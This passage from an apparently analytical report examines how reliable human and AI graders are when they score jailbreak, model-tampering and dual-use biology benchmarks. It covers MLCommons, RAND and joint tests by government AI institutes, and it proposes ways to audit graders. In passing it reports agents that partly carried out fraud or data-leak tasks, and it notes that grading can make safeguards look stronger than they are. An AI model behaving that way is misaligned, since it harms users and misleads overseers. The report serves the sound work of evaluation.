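The paper calls these figures inter-rater reliability, a term that covers several statistics that can give different values for the same grades. Two graders who each marked 30% of responses as correct at random would still agree on 58% of them (0.3² + 0.7²). If they actually agreed on 80%, Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A developer could honestly report either 80% or 0.52 as inter-rater reliability.

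The automated grader passed 16.4% of the responses that humans had labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they had labelled safe. MLCommons had tuned it to avoid passing unsafe responses, which tends to make it flag more safe ones. The team also used the labelled set to choose this grader over other candidates, so it may do worse on new responses.

The grader must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than the 37.9% it flagged on the labelled set. At that rate, it would have reported at least 37.9% of the benchmark responses as unsafe, even if all of them were safe. It reported only about 11% before the attacks and 19% under attack. The labelled set was probably harder to grade than the benchmark as a whole. An error rate measured on one set of responses therefore can't be used to correct a score on another. A grader for tampering tests needs to be checked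 on responses from tampered models.

MLCommons grades whether a response is unsafe, not whether it is correct. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, came closer to measuring recovered capability. The researchers asked language models for step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques that someone could use to make harmless stand-ins for biological threats. An automated grader scored 11 models using the researchers' rubrics.

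In preliminary checks, the automated grader matched human experts. Persaud and colleagues say a more rigorous study is needed to establish its accuracy. They also want to improve how their rubrics handle the order of steps. If a rubric only lists the necessary steps, a procedure with those steps in the wrong order would get full marks even though it would fail in a laboratory. The preliminary checks also don't show how many points a score would change if an expert regraded it.

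Two services that use the same AI model as a grader could report quite different scores if they instruct it differently. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of instructing AI graders, and the one that used a single rubric did best. According to RAND, it reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline AI graders. The best grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost, but for hazardous biology the relevant comparison is with experts.

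### Joint tests by government institutes

The government institutes that test AI models have compared their methods in a series of joint exercises. In November 2024 their network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, mainly to explore testing methods. The exercise showed that minor differences in method can affect the results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. For the second exercise, the institutes wrote detailed guides for their reviewers and discussed the criteria thoroughly, but Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the reviewers still found room for interpretation, even within a single language.

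*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third exercise, in which two AI agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks tested whether the agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two AI judges and human annotators marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

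The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Some agents started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Humans marked these attempts as fails because the agent had partly complied, while some judges marked them as passes because it had not finished. The human annotators also differed from each other in unclear cases, where some insisted on a pass or a fail and others preferred "not applicable".

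In a later exercise, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested the same three agents on the same 12 scenarios, six designed by each institute. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that both institutes used the same AI judge and the same criteria but built their testing software separately. The table shows the percentage of runs in which an agent met every criterion for correctness and safety.

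| Agent | Singapore's scenarios, run by Singapore | Singapore's scenarios, run by Korea | Korea's scenarios, run by Singapore | Korea's scenarios, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7 | 15.0 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| B | 58.3 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| C | 23.3 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 |

In five of the six pairs, the two scores are within five points of each other, but in the sixth they differ by 23 points. The same judge graded both sets of runs, so that gap must come from chance or from differences in the testing software, not from a change of grader. An outsider who reran a tampering test could get a different result for the same reasons. The scoring rule also magnified the gap, since an agent that missed one criterion failed the whole run. When Baek and colleagues counted the correctness criteria individually, agent B met 91.3% of them in Singapore's runs and 85.6% in Korea's.

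### Why a score can change when the model has not

MLCommons reported an average resilience gap of 19.8 points in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark and 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that the drop does not show that models have become safer, since the two versions used different models, prompts, attacks and graders. They plan a new grader for version 1.1, which could change the scores even if everything else stayed the same.

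A company can also update or retire a closed model that others use as a grader. Once OpenAI stops running o1-preview, nobody outside the company can use it to regrade gpt-oss's long-form biology answers, and if a newer model gives a different score, the change may come from the grader. A service that uses an open-weight grader can keep its own copy indefinitely.

Changing the grader's instructions can have the same effect. Hong, Wu and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025) had automated judges re-grade identical outputs and found that the measured success of attacks depended on which description of the harmful behaviour they gave the judge. In the third joint exercise, the judges' first instructions listed only ways to fail, and the judges sometimes flagged successful outcomes. The institutes rewrote the instructions to define passes as well.

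Results can also change when the pass mark does. MLCommons scores practical help from 0 to 2 and counts only a 2 as a violation. If it lowered the threshold to 1, responses that gave only general background would become violations, even though the graders' scores stayed the same. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published jailbreak success rates, partly because researchers define success differently. Some count any response that doesn't refuse, some require a real attempt, and others require the response to achieve the harmful aim.

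Chance also affects the score, since a model can answer the same question well on one attempt and badly on the next. In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, two open-weight models made ten attempts at each of 79 capture-the-flag challenges. A program can grade these without any judgement, yet one model had both successes and failures on 45 of them, and the other on 39.

A published margin of error may cover only the variation between runs on the same questions, as SecureBio's margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5's virology score seems to. That score averages at least ten runs of 322 questions. With a new set of 322 similar questions, its standard error would be about √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322), or 2.8 points. (The formula treats each question as either right or wrong, so it slightly overstates the error of an average over ten runs.) The same formula gives 5.1 points for World Class Biology,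 which has 96 questions and a reported margin of 0.6 points.

World Class Biology also needs a grader to apply a rubric, and a reader could not tell from its margin whether the grader was too strict in every run.

### Checking a grader without publishing the answers

The holder of a private test can let a second organization regrade a sample of the responses on the holder's premises. The second organization then publishes four counts: responses that both graders accepted, that both rejected, that only the first accepted, and that only the second accepted. These counts show how often the graders disagreed and whether one was stricter, without revealing anything about biology.

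Evaluators already use parts of this method, as the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises. Human reviewers checked 10% of the runs in the Singaporean and Korean exercise. In the third exercise, institutes from Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English annotations. OpenAI had one expert check its long-form grader. However, none of these checks involved an outside body regrading a tampered model's answers to a private weapons test.

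A second method is to plant responses already known to be correct or wrong among the real ones. For example, an outside body prepares 20 responses that its experts agree are correct and 20 that they agree are wrong, and the grader marks them without knowing which responses were planted. A grader that wrongly rejects a quarter of correct answers would reject about five of the 20 correct ones, and would have about a 0.3% chance of accepting them all. A grader that wrongly rejects only a tenth would still accept all 20 about 12% of the time, so detecting lower error rates requires more planted responses.

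The planted responses should come from tampered models, because their writing may be harder to mark than an expert's clear writing. The outside body must also be trustworthy, since anyone who can submit responses and see their marks can use the grader to confirm hazardous answers. It is unclear whether any grader of hazardous tests uses planted responses.

The third method is to store the responses and freeze the grader, keeping its exact model, instructions and settings. When a service adopts a new grader, it marks the old responses with both. If the old grader accepts 60 of the stored responses and the new one accepts 72, the change of grader accounts for the whole six-point rise. MLCommons already does part of this. It used one fixed grader for all the models and conditions in version 1.0, and it keeps the grader's configuration and the responses for authorised reviewers. Regrading those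 responses with the version 1.1 grader would show how much of any later change in scores came from the grader. A frozen grader still repeats its old mistakes, so the service also needs one of the other checks.

### How much disagreement the invented claim can survive

The invented claim rests on 60 correct responses out of 200 (30%) against 124 (62%). A second grader could weaken it in two ways.

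Suppose first that a grader makes the same kinds of mistake on both models. It rejects a share m of the correct responses and accepts a share f of the wrong ones. If a share p of the responses are really correct, the reported score is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The reported gap between the two models is then the true gap multiplied by (1 − m − f). If the true scores were 30% and 62%, a grader with MLCommons' error rates of 16.4% and 37.9% would report about 52% and 66%. The gap would shrink from 32 points to 15, and the safeguard would seem to remove about a fifth of the model's knowledge instead of half. Errors like these can hide much of a safeguard's effect, but they can't make a safeguard with no effect appear to have one.

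Grading errors that affect one model more than the other can change the comparison between them. Suppose the developer's grader was too strict only with the safeguarded model, perhaps because tampering had garbled its writing. The table shows what would happen if a second grader accepted more of that model's responses and left the unprotected model's score at 62%.

| Extra responses accepted | Safeguarded model's new score | Effect on the claim |
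|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31.5% | The safeguard no longer halves the score |
| 11 | 35.5% | The model exceeds a 35% limit |
| 46 | 53% | Chance could explain the remaining 9-point gap |
| 64 | 62% | The gap disappears |

Even if the graders disagreed on many responses, the results would still support a claim that the safeguard lowers recovered capability, but they might not support a claim that the model stays below a fixed limit. The score would exceed the 35% limit if the second grader accepted just 11 of the 140 responses that the first one rejected.

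The AI judges in the third joint exercise disagreed with people on at least 15% of tasks, and 15% would be 30 of these 200 responses. The effect on the score depends on the direction of the disagreements. If the second grader accepted 15 responses that the first had rejected and rejected 15 that the first had accepted, the score would still be 30%. If it accepted the original 60 and 30 more, the score would be 45%. The agreement rate would be the same in both cases, but the four counts would differ.

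A second grader with little time should therefore start with the responses most likely to change the conclusion, which are the safeguarded model's rejected responses and the unprotected model's accepted ones. Marking the first group too strictly or the second too leniently makes the safeguard look better. If 11 of the 140 rejected responses were correct, an expert who reread 50 of the 140 at random would find about four of them on average, and would miss all 11 less than 1% of the time. The developer should shuffle the two models' responses together so the expert can't tell which model wrote them.

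### Measuring agreement on hazardous answers

The experiment on who pays the graders could also show how much grading varies between bodies, if five of its ten tampered models had a safeguard and five did not. Two independent bodies would mark the same 2,000 responses without knowing which model wrote each one. If they disagreed on 15% of the responses, the study could detect whether one body was more lenient towards the safeguarded models, as long as the difference exceeded three or four percentage points. An AI grader could mark the same responses under two sets of instructions, and again after its next update.

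The researchers should repeat the study with open-ended questions on a harmless subject and publish all the questions, responses and scores. If the grading bodies agreed about as often on these questions as on the hazardous ones, a new grader could publicly show that it is reliable before it handled a private test.

One careful grader would be enough to support a difference as large as 30% against 62% if the two bodies' scores for each model were usually within five points of each other and neither body was more lenient towards the safeguarded models. If their scores matched for the unprotected models but differed by ten points or more for the safeguarded ones, a developer would need a second grader's scores before claiming that its model stayed below a limit.
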